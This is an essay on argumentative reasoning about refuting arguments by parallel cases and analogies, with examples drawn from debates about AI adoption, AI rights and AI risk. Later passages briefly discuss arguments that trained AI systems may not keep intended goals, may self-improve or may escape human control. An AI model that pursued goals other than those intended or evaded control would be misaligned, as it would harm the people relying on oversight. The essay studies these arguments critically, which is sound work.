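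Govier (2002), in *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?*, replies that a principle that takes so much work to find can't have been part of the original argument. The critic has reconstructed the argument, and people may dispute whether the reconstruction is accurate. This is a fair warning to the economist, because if he has to think hard to come up with the engineer's principle, he has probably added some of it himself.

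Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, goes further, partly because of his experience in the classroom. Before he teaches the violinist case, he shows his students several principles that would permit abortion after rape, and some students reject them all. The violinist case then changes some of these students' minds. Some now accept a principle they had rejected, while others accept abortion after rape but still won't endorse any principle. It is hard to say that the analogy reminded the second group of a principle they already held.

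His best example comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. A group of Black women sued General Motors for failing to hire enough Black women. The company had hired white women and Black men, and the court dismissed the case because the statute named race and sex as grounds of discrimination but not the two in combination. White men who sue for reverse discrimination also complain about a combination of race and sex, yet Crenshaw found that no court had dismissed their suits for that reason. She concluded that the courts should have either let the women's case go ahead or dismissed both kinds of case.

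Guarini points out that one reader might want all such cases to go ahead and another might want the courts to dismiss them all. Both can accept Crenshaw's argument, because she asks only for equal treatment. The economist can likewise tell the engineer to keep both electricity and smartphones or drop both, and they don't have to agree on which.

Guarini also complains that Waller's scheme doesn't allow for degrees. A principle either implies something about a case or it doesn't, whereas two cases can be more or less alike. He finds Crenshaw's comparison closer than Thomson's, even if both are good enough. Precedents also vary by degree. Electricity and smartphones both needed new equipment, but a factory owner had to do much more with it than someone who buys a phone. If the engineer discounts electricity heavily and smartphones slightly, a rule that only mentions new equipment can't capture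 her position as a comparison that allows for degrees can.

Juthe sides with Guarini. To decide whether two cases are analogous, he says, we ask which features of one correspond to features of the other and which of them determine the verdict. This takes the same judgement of relevance as writing a principle, but he thinks the judgement is easier to make about a concrete case. Botting (2018), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, defends the deductive reading against Juthe but grants that more analogous cases seem to strengthen an argument in a way that this reading doesn't explain. Liao (2024) argues that we cannot reduce arguments by analogy to arguments of another kind.

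Juthe and Guarini seem right about how to begin the test. "Smartphones needed new equipment too" is a complete challenge, and the engineer may concede at once. But suppose she answers that phone buyers didn't have to install anything. She and the economist then need to know whether installation is what made electricity a poor guide, and they can't find out by comparing the two cases more closely. Most people have a firm view about whether they may disconnect themselves from a violinist, but hardly anyone has a trustworthy intuition about how much we can learn about AI from electric motors. Someone will have to say which features matter and why, and then look for evidence.

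### When an objector counts every difference

Some opponents answer every comparison by saying that the two things are different. Juthe describes their reply as a sentence with blanks that almost anything can fill, "that's not the same thing, that is about ___ and not ___". Such opponents can easily dismiss a parallel argument this way. He advises offering a counterexample instead, which forces them to say which features count.

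He cites a 2006 Swedish newspaper editorial opposing a proposal to give the government wider powers to bug people and log their internet use. Supporters said that anyone with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. The editorial asked why most of us lock the door when we use the toilet. If we read this as a parallel argument, a supporter can reply that using the toilet is nothing like using the internet. That reply fails if the example is instead a counterexample to the claim that people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched. The supporter then needs a better claim, perhaps one with an exception for natural needs, and has to explain why the exception doesn't cover private conversation.

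The economist could also ask the engineer which technologies can teach us something about AI, instead of insisting that smartphones are like electricity. If she says "the ones that needed no new physical equipment", he can mention smartphones. If she then says "the ones that firms didn't have to install", he has a claim he can check.

Juthe admits that this works only if the original argument was deductive. Otherwise the critic has attacked a straw man. A doctor who says that red spots and a fever point to measles isn't refuted by one patient who has both but doesn't have measles. If the engineer holds only that new equipment tends to slow things down, one technology that needed it and still spread quickly doesn't refute her. The economist would have to go back to comparing cases and ask how much weight she gives to each.

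Juthe also remarks that everyday arguments are often so vague that the people making them haven't decided what the structure is. A critic's reading can then affect how they understand their own argument. So a critic who presses the engineer for a strict rule may talk her into one she didn't hold before, and then refute it. That refutation wouldn't show whether her original worry about electricity was sound.

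### Philo's plant

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine because it has so many intricately connected parts. Machines come from intelligent designers, so the world probably does too. Philo answers with a parallel argument, which Juthe paraphrases. The world also resembles a plant, and plants grow from seeds, so the world probably grew from a seed. The two arguments are about equally strong, so neither should convince anyone.

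Philo only needs Cleanthes to see that his way of arguing leads just as easily to a conclusion he would never accept, so Philo doesn't have to believe in a cosmic seed himself. His approach is a little different from the economist's, who used a second precedent to attack an objection, while Philo uses one to attack an argument from precedent. Someone could use Philo's method against the economist by finding a technology that resembles AI as closely as electricity does but that firms took up quickly.

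Philo's reply works only if the two arguments are about equally strong. If Cleanthes can show that the world is much more like a watch than a cabbage, he can keep his conclusion, though with less confidence. Even if Philo is right about their strength, the world may still have had a designer.

Juthe brings up the *Dialogues* because he thinks they count against Waller. The speakers compare the world with one thing after another and appeal to the reader's sense of what it is most like. Neither states a principle about which kinds of complexity need a designer, and any such principle would be as controversial as the conclusion. Their reliance on comparisons might also explain why the question is so hard to settle.

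### Created minds

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza use the same kind of reasoning in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Their argument has two premises. First, if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Second, there could be AI systems that differ from human beings in no relevant way. They conclude that some possible AI systems would deserve much the same consideration as we do.

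The first premise is close to Juthe's rule against judging like cases differently, so most of the argument is about the second premise. An objector has to name a relevant difference, and one candidate is that people created the AI. The objector says that because the AI owes us its existence, we may treat it as we please.

The covering principle would be that a being has little or no claim on whoever brought it into existence. But children owe their existence to their parents, and few people think this lets parents treat them as they please. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude nearly the opposite, that if we created such beings, we would probably owe them more than we owe human strangers, just as parents owe more to their children than to strangers.

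The objector can narrow the principle to beings whose creation was planned, as engineers plan an AI. But some parents plan a child with the help of doctors and a laboratory, and this doesn't weaken the child's claims on them. The objector could instead narrow the principle to beings made in a factory. That version passes the test, since no child is made in a factory, but the objector then has to explain why a being's place of origin should affect how much its suffering counts.

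This refutation is stronger than the one the economist gave the engineer, which depended on her liking smartphones. Almost everyone rejects the idea that parents may do what they like with their children, so this critic doesn't need to know anything special about the objector.

The test refutes only the objection that AI systems were created. The objection that they lack consciousness is different, because applying it to human beings doesn't take away any conscious person's standing. It is also compatible with Schwitzgebel and Garza's conclusion, which is about possible systems that would share every relevant feature with us, not about whether any actual system does.

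### How audiences react

A person who refutes an argument in this way may still make a bad impression. Whaley, in *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, argues that people who answer an opponent with an analogy usually attack the opponent as well as offering a counterargument. In 1988, for example, US Secretary of State George Shultz raised the possibility of seeking a quick vote on military aid if a cease-fire in Nicaragua broke down. Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, said this was like discussing terms for divorce during a wedding ceremony. The comparison implies that the idea is premature and that only a fool would suggest it.

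Whaley tested the effect on listeners in *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998). Each participant received one of four messages, with the rebuttal either made by analogy or stated plainly. Participants judged the communicator who used the analogy to be less ethical and less competent.

Juthe reprints one pair of messages, about whaling. Both say that many whale populations are recovering and that minke whales are plentiful. One version then compares opposing all whaling because some species are threatened to saying that nobody should eat pork because one breed of pig is dying out. The other, plain version says that the argument leaves out the whales that are not threatened.

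The two versions differ in content as well as tone. The plain one includes an explanation of what is wrong with the argument, while readers of the one about pigs have to work it out themselves. Those readers may have disliked the ridicule, the lack of explanation, or both. If the lack of explanation bothered them, a critic could avoid some of the damage by giving the parallel argument and then pointing out the suspected mistake.

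Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, repeated the design with different questions. Participants found the communicator who used an analogy less likable, but the researchers detected no significant difference in attitudes towards the messages, though they could have missed a small one.

Juthe suggests choosing a comparison that doesn't make the other person look stupid and, if possible, one from the same field, because people tend to distrust comparisons between distant things. The economist's use of smartphones fits both suggestions, since the engineer brought them up herself and they are a technology, like electricity and AI. It would be worse to tell her that she might as well ignore the history of bread because bakers need ovens, since that comparison is more distant and more likely to make her look stupid.

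Research on misinformation is somewhat more encouraging. In *The Cranky Uncle game* (2022), Cook, Ecker and colleagues recommend parallel arguments to teachers because they make an abstract mistake concrete and don't require much background knowledge. Their game about climate misinformation uses many of them in cartoons. Emily Vraga and colleagues had already tested corrections of this kind, some explaining the faulty logic and some using humour, in *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (2019). The corrections reduced false beliefs about the HPV vaccine but not about climate change or gun control, on which Cook and colleagues observe that people's views are more entrenched. They also report an eye-tracking study in which cartoons with parallel arguments drew more attention than corrections without humour, and made misinformation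 about the vaccine less credible.

A later experiment had better results on climate change. *Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram* (Vraga, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used a national sample to test corrections of the false claim that carbon dioxide emissions are good because carbon dioxide is plant food. According to Cook, in Cranky Uncle's *Which counters misinformation better*, one of the five groups saw only this claim, and the others also saw a correction before or after it. The factual correction said that plants also need a suitable temperature and a steady supply of water. The logical correction explained that the claim oversimplifies what plants need, and included a cartoon making a parallel argument about ice cream. The logical correction reduced belief in the claim in either position. The factual one worked as well when it came after the claim, but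 had no effect when it came before.

Cook cautions that this is a single study and that other topics and fallacies need testing. It is also hard to credit the result to the parallel argument itself, because the people who saw the ice cream cartoon also read an explanation of the fallacy. They were ordinary readers who had not made the bad argument themselves, and they had less to lose than the engineer does.

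The Instagram study's measure also doesn't fit what a parallel argument is supposed to do. The researchers asked whether people still believed the false claim, which is sensible when the claim is known to be false. But nobody yet knows whether firms will take five years or fifty to adapt to AI, and a listener who understood the economist's reply perfectly might still expect five years for reasons unrelated to smartphones. To find out whether replies like his work, an experimenter would have to ask people what they think of the engineer's argument separately from what they think of her forecast.

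## The view that the test is itself a fallible analogy

When the economist brings up smartphones, he assumes that the engineer's objection to the electricity analogy works the same way against smartphones. This assumption is itself an analogy, so the engineer can answer it as she answered his first argument, by citing a difference.

A commenter called Gilbert argues under Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex that anyone who says an argument proves too much is relying on an analogy, and that if the analogy is bad, an opponent can use an equally bad one to show that the accusation also proves too much. In one of his examples, taken from Wikipedia, someone condemns slavery because some masters beat their slaves, and a critic replies that this would also condemn marriage, because some husbands beat their wives. Gilbert objects that treating people as objects is the point of slavery but an abuse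 in marriage. He concludes that accusing an argument of proving too much is very often a disguised way of begging the question.

### The regress

The economist makes the first move when he says that smartphones needed new equipment too, so the engineer's objection would rule them out.

The engineer makes the second point by applying the test to the economist's own reply. Suppose a hospital took six years to build a new wing, and its manager says this is no guide to how soon the nurses will take up new software, because the wing had to be built. The engineer says that, by the economist's reasoning, the manager would also have to ignore how soon the nurses took up new thermometers, because a factory had to make them. That would be silly, so the economist's reply proves too much.

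The economist's third move is to cite a difference. Nurses can use a thermometer on the day it arrives, whereas smartphones were much less useful until phone companies had put up masts across the country. The engineer can answer that buyers didn't have to put up the masts, and the economist can look for a case in which that made no difference. Each keeps claiming that two arguments are alike or different, and the test's six steps include no rule for stopping.

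### Arguments that stand or fall together

Woods and Hudak introduce their theory of what the economist is claiming with two deliberately silly arguments. In one, the cat is on the mat, and if the cat is on the mat then the dog is in the manger, so the dog is in the manger. The other has premises about Bill's love for Sue and the state of the market, and a conclusion about the memory capacity of the human brain. The arguments have no subject in common, but both have the form "p; if p then q; so q", so nobody can consistently call one valid and the other invalid.

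Woods and Hudak call what the two arguments share their deep structure, as opposed to their surface wording. On their theory, an argument from analogy has four steps:

1. Argument A has a deep structure that settles how well its premises support its conclusion.
2. Argument B has the same deep structure.
3. So B's premises support its conclusion equally well.
4. So A and B are good or bad together.

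They think people need such arguments most in a stand-off, when each side dismisses whatever the other offers as irrelevant or question-begging. A comparison with some other case gives both sides something new to discuss. It settles the dispute only if they agree that the two arguments are analogous and agree on whether the second one is good.

Anyone can see the structure of the argument about the cat, but somebody has to describe the structure of the one about the violinist. Woods and Hudak do this by treating each detail as a case of something more general. Sharing your kidneys is a case of vital dependency, and being unable to walk the dog is a case of restricted movement. They admit that a general description may fit only one of the arguments, or fit one better than the other, and they call such an analogy "soft". In complex cases people may also doubt whether anyone has described the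 structure adequately.

The economist has this problem. Wiring a factory and buying a smartphone both involve new physical equipment, so under that description the objection applies to both. But wiring a factory is also work that a firm must finish before it can operate differently, and buying a phone hardly fits that description. The economist can't show that the first description is the right one just by pointing out that it fits.

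Guarini (2001), in *On the Limits of the Woods-Hudak Reconstruction of Analogical Argument*, doubts that we can always complete such a description. He considers Woods and Hudak's own case of conjoined twins, one of whom depends on the other to live. Nearly everything on their list for the violinist also fits the twins, yet Guarini thinks it would be wrong for the stronger twin to disconnect the other. One could add to the list that the kidnapped person has never lived like this before, and that forcing such people to stay connected would have grave consequences for others.

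Guarini then imagines that the violinist has a brother, Jack, who owes him his life. Jack signs a contract to stay connected, takes a large fee and disconnects himself, and the doctors reconnect him by force. To supply the grave consequences, Guarini adds a mob that will riot if the violinist lives. Jack's case now fits everything on the longer list, but it is far from obvious that he may leave. One could add a condition that the connected person must have done nothing to create an obligation, but then someone can imagine an obligation that a further obligation overrides, and the list may never end.

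A person can accept a rule that ends with "other things being equal" and still say that other things aren't equal here, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. Guarini notes that American law functions with such rules. The first Restatement of Torts, a legal reference work, says that an exact definition of a trade secret is not possible and lists six factors to consider instead.

He thinks people can still assess these arguments. Suppose a man sees someone who looks exactly like Jill enter Jill's house, and concludes that she is at home. The man then learns that Jill has an identical twin, then that a family friend says the twin is abroad, and then that the friend is a compulsive liar. His conclusion becomes doubtful, then reasonable, then doubtful again, and we can follow why at every stage. The engineer and the economist can judge each other's differences in the same way, but neither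 can be sure of having heard them all.

### Every argument has a bad form

The logician Gerald Massey found a problem with condemning any argument by its form. Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, traces part of the problem to a 1967 paper by James Oliver. An argument has many forms, depending on how much detail one keeps, and it is valid if at least one of them is valid. Showing that one form is invalid therefore doesn't show that the argument is invalid, because another of its forms may be valid.

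*A good argument that bad arguments are bad* (Botting, 2014) gives the example "Roses are red and Einstein was a genius, so Einstein was a genius". This has the invalid form "p, so q" if we treat the premise as a single unit, but the valid form "p and q, so q" if we split the premise at "and".

Nobody can check all the forms either, because logicians keep discovering new ones. "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" is plainly a good argument, but its formal validity was in question until the philosopher Donald Davidson found a suitable form. Massey concluded that logicians can prove that good arguments are valid but have no general way to prove that bad ones are invalid. We can still reject an argument when we know that its premises are true and its conclusion is false, but we hardly need logic to do so.

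Suppose someone says that AI differs from animals in its training, so evolution is a poor guide to how AI will behave. This argument has the form "it differs, so it does not count", which is a bad form because it would rule out every precedent. But the argument may also have the form "the precedent's behaviour depended on the process that produced it, and a different process produced AI, so the precedent is a poor guide to AI's behaviour". An argument of this second form can be good or bad, and we can't tell which from the fact that the first form is bad. A critic might reply that AI also differs from dogs, which the objector accepts as a precedent, but that reply refutes only the vaguest version of the objection.

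Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, argues that refutation by analogy refutes itself. Every argument has the form "something, therefore something", and so does the bad argument "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain". If sharing a form with a bad argument were enough to make an argument bad, every argument would be bad, including any refutation by analogy. Davies concludes that the best we can hope for is a "folklore" of fallacies.

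That conclusion is too strong, because a sensible critic doesn't accept just any shared form as a basis for comparison. Finocchiaro adopts a repair by Thomas McKay, under which a bad form is grounds for rejecting an argument only if the form includes every detail likely to affect the argument's validity. "Something, therefore something" leaves out nearly all of those details. Whether a form includes enough is a matter of degree, and people may change their minds about it. Finocchiaro therefore treats refutation by parallel argument as ordinary reasoning from analogy, which people assess by discussing similarities and differences.

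He shows how a difference can rightly defeat a parallel. Oliver had given an odd but valid argument: if something is red, everything is red; everything is red; so something is red. A critic might reply that one could equally argue that if Ronald Reagan lives in San Diego, he lives in California; he lives in California; so he lives in San Diego. The two arguments look alike, but "something is red" follows from "everything is red", whereas a person can live in California without living in San Diego. The first argument is therefore still valid even though the second is not.

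Botting thinks that a bad form is evidence against an argument, though not proof. The evidence is strong when it is hard to see what better form the argument could have, as with "Roses are red, so Einstein was a genius", and weak when a better form is easy to find. This is a sensible way to treat objections about AI. If an objector can add nothing to "AI is different" when asked, the critic has good reason to think the objection has no better form. But if the objector can explain what about training matters, the critic has left out part of her argument.

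### The criminal boyfriend

Another commenter on Slate Star Codex imagined someone using the test to reject a reasonable argument. A father tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that this proves too much, because Martin Luther King was a criminal and wouldn't have been a bad influence.

One reader thought her reply was fair because the father's accusation was too general. Another, Eric Rall, pointed out that the father could be making a statistical argument. If criminals are more likely than other people to be bad influences, a criminal record is evidence against the boyfriend, though not conclusive.

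King's example has little effect on this argument. Suppose that 60 of every 100 young men with a criminal record are bad influences, compared with 10 of every 100 without one. The other 40 men with a record already include people like King, so mentioning him doesn't change the figures. The daughter has refuted the rule that every criminal is a bad influence, but her father can rely on the difference in rates instead.

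She would have a better reply if her boyfriend's crimes were like King's. Rall notes that King broke unjust laws to protest them, which is very different from robbing liquor stores. If the boyfriend's only arrest was at a sit-in, the figure for criminals in general is the wrong one.

If the engineer means only that technologies which needed new equipment are usually poor guides to AI, smartphones do not refute her, just as King does not refute the father. But the father can make an exception for King because he knows a great deal about him besides his record. To make an exception for smartphones, the engineer likewise needs some further fact about them that makes up for their need for new equipment. A probabilistic objection therefore needs a probabilistic test, in which the objector has to supply such a fact but a single exception does not count as a refutation.

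### Loose wording

One of Alexander's readers dislikes the test because it often feels like an attempt to embarrass people for not making their wording "airtight". Used this way, the test conflicts with the principle of charity, which is to look for the most reasonable version of what someone says. The reader adds that the right answer to the accusation is often a subtle distinction, which an audience will tend to see as an excuse.

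The argument about slavery and marriage is a good example. Another reader pointed out that the beatings count against slavery because slaves had no way to leave. Someone who had this in mind but said only that some masters beat their slaves has expressed a good argument badly. In a public debate he may not get the chance to explain, and an audience with three minutes to spare may not notice that the comparison with marriage is bad.

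This is a fair complaint about how people use the test, and a critic can answer most of it by asking what the other person means before offering a parallel. If the engineer confirms that she means any new equipment, the economist's point about smartphones becomes stronger, because she can no longer say that he misread her.

### When reasons compete

Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, agrees with Woods and Hudak that analogies compare arguments, but thinks their theory fails when reasons compete. In his example, the head of NATO urged European governments not to use the economic crisis as an excuse to cut defence spending, because Europe had to be ready for new conflicts. The columnist Miguel Pasquau replied that, for the same reason, they should not cut education, because Europe also had to be ready for a globalised economy.

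Suppose both arguments are good, but controlling the budget deficit is an even stronger reason to cut education. Someone who favours the cut accepts the argument about defence and the comparison with education, but rejects the conclusion about education. On Alhambra's reading of Woods and Hudak, this person is inconsistent. Yet people weigh reasons like this all the time. If I have promised to meet a friend and see a child drowning on the way, the promise is still a reason to keep going, but saving the child is a stronger reason to stop.

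Alhambra's solution is that a good analogy of this kind passes on only a reason worth considering, which we must then weigh against the others. The economist's comparison therefore shows only that if needing new equipment is a reason to distrust electricity as a precedent, it is also a reason to distrust smartphones. The engineer may still trust smartphones on balance, for example because they spread recently and depend on software, as AI does.

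Other analogies compare how reasons for and against something are weighed. A Spanish cardinal had objected to using cells from aborted fetuses to develop a Covid-19 vaccine. The writer Agapito López Villa asked him to imagine a youth whom the state has unjustly executed and a patient who needs the youth's heart. He suggested that if saving the patient outweighs the horror of how the youth died, saving lives with a vaccine should outweigh the horror of how the fetuses died. To show that the engineer's final judgement is inconsistent, the economist would have to make a similar comparison and show that the balance of reasons for and against trusting electricity is about the same as for smartphones. This is much harder than observing that both needed equipment.

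Alhambra still allows a charge of inconsistency against anyone who accepts a reason in one case but rejects it in a parallel case without giving grounds for the difference.

### Whether the principle comes first

The worry that a critic invents the covering principle predates the dispute with Waller. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, resists adding a hidden general premise to arguments from analogy. Alhambra (2023), in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, reports that Govier finds this uncharitable because the added premise is generally less plausible than the conclusion it is meant to support.

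Alhambra agrees with her that we can often judge an analogy by looking for relevant differences between the cases. When Virginia's Supreme Court allowed the removal of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, a local resident opposed building anything new on its base. She said it would be like having to work on a bad painting that someone else had started. One could answer that Americans should not forget their past, however painful, whereas nobody has a similar reason to keep a bad painting. If true, this is a relevant difference, and we can find it without a general rule about bases and canvases.

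On Alhambra's view, principles are by-products of good comparisons, and they allow exceptions. In the 1970s, American law did not treat sexual assault within marriage as rape. Campaigners compared it with assaults the law already recognised as rape, and rebutted supposed differences such as the claim that a wife had consented by marrying. They could hardly start from the rule that marital rape is rape, because they were trying to establish that rule.

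If Alhambra is right, one awkward case may be an exception to the engineer's covering principle without refuting it. She still has to explain why smartphones, rather than electricity, should be the exception.

### How much of the test survives

The regress can stop at any case that both sides accept and agree is parallel. Alexander made a similar point when he answered Gilbert on Slate Star Codex. He granted that one can always criticise the analogy, but said the analogy is often much clearer than the original dispute. In the Bigfoot example he had kept the whole argument and changed one word. If the two sides can't find such a case, neither has refuted the other.

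Even an unfinished regress can be useful. After three moves, the engineer and the economist had gone from asking whether a technology needed new equipment to asking who had to install it. That is a better question, and they can look for evidence in the history of factories and phones. The test has worked if its only purpose is to make the engineer state a narrower principle.

As a refutation, the test is only as strong as the comparison behind it. The Bigfoot reply is strong because the parallel is close, but the daughter's reply about King is weak because her father can accept it without changing his mind about her boyfriend. The economist's reply about smartphones is in between. It shows that the engineer needs to give him an explanation, and if she can't, it refutes her objection as stated.

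She can't avoid this by saying that analogies are too unreliable to refute anyone. Her forecast rests on an analogy between smartphones and AI, which is at least as doubtful as the economist's comparison between two uses of the same objection. If she rejects his comparison merely because it is an analogy, she has to reject her own as well.

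## The view that no precedent applies to AI

When the economist points out that the engineer's objection to electricity also rules out smartphones, the engineer can instead agree that smartphones are no guide to AI. She loses the evidence for her figure of five years, but she is no longer inconsistent. Some people go further and reject every precedent for AI.

### Accepting the result

Logicians call the two ways of responding *modus ponens* ("if P then Q; P; so Q") and *modus tollens* ("if P then Q; not Q; so not P"). *Some Good and Bad Forms of Argument*, a short guide to logic, uses the example of burglars who must have forced the lock if they came in by the front door. A detective who knows that they used the front door can infer that they forced the lock, while one who finds the lock undamaged can infer that they got in some other way.

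The engineer's principle is that technologies that needed new equipment are no guide to AI. She and the economist agree that, if this is true, smartphones are no guide to AI. The economist expects her to say that smartphones are a guide and so give up the principle, by modus tollens. She can instead keep the principle and conclude that smartphones are no guide, by modus ponens. Both arguments are valid, which is why people say that one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens.

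*One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, illustrates the saying with two mathematical examples from Timothy Gowers. Suppose that a fraction p/q is the square root of 2, so that p² = 2q². The factor 2 occurs an even number of times in p² and an odd number of times in 2q². Since p² and 2q² are equal, some integer would have to be both even and odd. Mathematicians call this absurd and conclude that no such fraction exists. In the second example, suppose that some number i solves the equation x² = −1. It can't be positive, negative or zero, which also sounds absurd, but mathematicians kept i and accepted a new kind of number.

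Whether a strange result is a refutation or a discovery depends on what else one would have to give up to accept it. Accepting i only meant giving up the assumption that every number lies on the number line, while accepting an integer that was both even and odd would have meant giving up basic arithmetic.

The engineer's principle implies that smartphones are no guide, so she can't be more confident of the principle than of that implication. If she is 90% sure that smartphones are a good guide, she can be at most 10% sure of the principle. She could instead be 80% sure of the principle, but then she can be at most 20% sure that smartphones are a good guide. Both positions are consistent, and to choose between them she needs evidence about how much new equipment slows firms down.

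*One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that this way of keeping a premise can license fanaticism. It quotes Thomas Nagel on the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who holds that general biological evidence should not dissuade a Christian who believes in the resurrection by faith. The engineer would be doing something similar if she kept her principle whatever it ruled out. She can easily give up smartphones as a precedent. But office computers were new physical equipment too, and it is much harder to believe that the way firms adopted them can teach us nothing about how firms will adopt AI, which they now use on those machines.

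Her principle about equipment doesn't apply to double-entry bookkeeping, so she would need a broader difference to reject every precedent. "AI is unlike anything before it" is broad enough, and she can consistently use it to reject both smartphones and electricity as precedents. But she still needs a reason to think that AI is unlike everything else in a way that matters.

### When direct evidence takes over

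*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a different reason for giving up precedents. It criticizes the argument that because evolution "wanted" humans to spread their genes as much as possible and humans turned out to want other things, AI systems will not share the goals that people try to give them. The essayist partly agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is bad, and lists several technical differences between evolution and AI training. The essay also makes a separate case against using analogies at all.

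The essay starts with two arguments about war. The first is that most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, so the next war will probably have fewer than a million. This is a reasonable start, and one could improve it by looking only at modern wars or by adding what one knows about a conflict that seems likely. The second argument uses the same premise to conclude that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million casualties. The essayist calls this absurd, because almost any direct evidence about that war, however uncertain, will outweigh the statistics about wars in general.

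In the essayist's view, a comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005. Since then, researchers have trained many AI systems and watched how they behave in situations unlike their training. The essayist adds that in 2015 it seemed very likely that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would have easily observed goals, because intelligence and goals go together in animals, but later systems could hold an intelligent conversation with little or no sign of pursuing goals.

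That example shows that a natural comparison with animals misled people about one kind of AI. But intelligence and goals may not remain separate, since companies now train AI systems to carry out long tasks on their own.

The engineer's argument needed a covering principle, and hers turned out to cover smartphones too. The argument about evidence avoids this problem because the essayist can accept that a precedent still counts for something and claim only that stronger evidence now outweighs it. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim, a precedent favours it 8 to 1, and independent direct evidence counts against it 1,024 to 1. The combined odds are 128 to 1 against, so ignoring the precedent would change few people's decisions. If the direct evidence counted against the claim only 2 to 1, the combined odds would be 4 to 1 in favour because of the precedent. The case for ignoring precedents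 therefore depends on how strong the direct evidence is on the particular question.

A friend who read the essay asked for a better analogy. The essayist had none, and concluded that if evolution is the best one available, "we should not be using analogies at all". Suppose you tell someone that objects in space don't move like objects in the air, and they ask what the motion is like, then. The essayist thinks the right answer is that it is like nothing in their daily life, and they will have to learn it as it is. (A footnote allows another answer, which is to play the space-flight game *Kerbal Space Program* for fifty hours.)

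The rocket example works because physicists have a theory to teach instead. Newton's laws cover both a satellite and a thrown ball, and they explain how air resistance makes part of our experience with balls misleading. Nobody has a comparably good theory of how AI systems will behave after training, so learning AI as it is mostly means running experiments.

The essayist admits in a footnote that the argument about war is itself an analogy. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the argument's rule does not depend on AI resembling a war. The rule is that good evidence about a particular case usually outweighs what you know about cases of that general kind.

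Some commenters under the essay agreed that people should stop using analogies and gather evidence. Another thought the phrase "the evolution argument" was unfair, because evolution is only one piece of evidence for the real argument. According to this commenter, the real argument is that when a training process makes a complicated system score well, you can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so you can't safely infer how it will behave in new situations without studying it further. If that is right, much of the worry remains even for someone who rejects evolution as a precedent.

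### A difference for every occasion

The essayist dismissed a precedent that makes AI look dangerous. *But AI is Different*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and on Substack in 2026, criticizes people who dismiss reassuring ones. They reply that a sufficiently advanced AI will be different when someone argues that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, or that practical limits such as the supply of computing hardware will prevent AI from rapidly improving itself.

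The post describes three ways of making this reply. The first is to say that nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so no statistics about anything else apply to it. The second is to treat intelligence as a solution to every problem, so that a clever enough system will find a way round any obstacle a sceptic names. The third is to describe the future system so loosely that one can give it any feature that would distinguish it from the precedent under discussion. The result, according to the post, is a belief that no observation can change, whether of history or of present systems. The post gives this as the reason well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

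Some people talk somewhat like this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to two sceptics of rapid progress, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement that will make the sceptics' calculations about what it can't do "moot". But the group expects this to happen some time in the next two to ten years, and refers readers to long forecasts that explain why. Its claim makes some of today's evidence irrelevant, but it will have been wrong if ten years pass without such a loop.

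Observations can also change this belief sooner than that. *But AI is Different* says that current systems show no self-improvement. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that developers are starting to use AI to speed up AI development, and suggests that the trend may be bending upward as a result. Anyone who expected otherwise should change their mind a little.

So the complaint is fair against an objector who can't say what would count against the claimed difference. That is worth asking anyone who says that AI is different, ideally before looking at the next precedent.

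The second part of the post is headed "it proves too much", but it never derives a false conclusion from the reasoning behind "AI is different". It instead quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely about questions such as "the working class" versus "the people" and missed what mattered more for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurship. It then argues that historians still can't agree on what ended slavery, despite full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do even worse. These are reasons to think that such arguments are unreliable, but an unreliable argument doesn't necessarily prove too much.

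Someone could use the argument that no precedent applies to AI to claim that people born today will live to a thousand. If a doctor objected that the longest human lives have hardly lengthened, they could reply that sufficiently advanced medicine will overcome every cause of death. Most people who say that AI is different would reject this argument, so they need to explain what AI has that future medicine lacks. They might answer that AI can help build its successor and a medicine can't. Their case would then depend on that difference, which a sceptic can examine.

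The post's own argument about history has a similar weakness. If we can't tell why past events happened, we can't tell why people managed to control others in the past, and so can't tell whether the same causes would work on AI. A self-described autonomous AI agent makes this point in a comment on the Substack version, saying that putting AI in a familiar category is as uncertain as taking it out of one. The commenter adds that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the stakes are lopsided, but that conclusion needs a further argument about the stakes.

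The Russian example holds up better against this objection because it is a precedent for how people argue about the future, and it is still people who are arguing about AI. However strange AI is, its strangeness doesn't make them wiser forecasters than the Mensheviks were.

Another commenter under the post replies that history can't settle some questions. This commenter thinks past technologies are a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But the commenter is not very persuaded that AI won't automate all human intellectual work just because electricity, television and phones didn't, since there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. To estimate how likely humans are to lose control of their future, the commenter sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking, but grants that no approach is especially good.

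This reply is sensible, but it is very different from the view that no precedent applies. If the reply is right, whether a precedent applies depends on the conclusion being drawn, and history does help answer the economist's question of how fast firms will adapt.

### What the position costs

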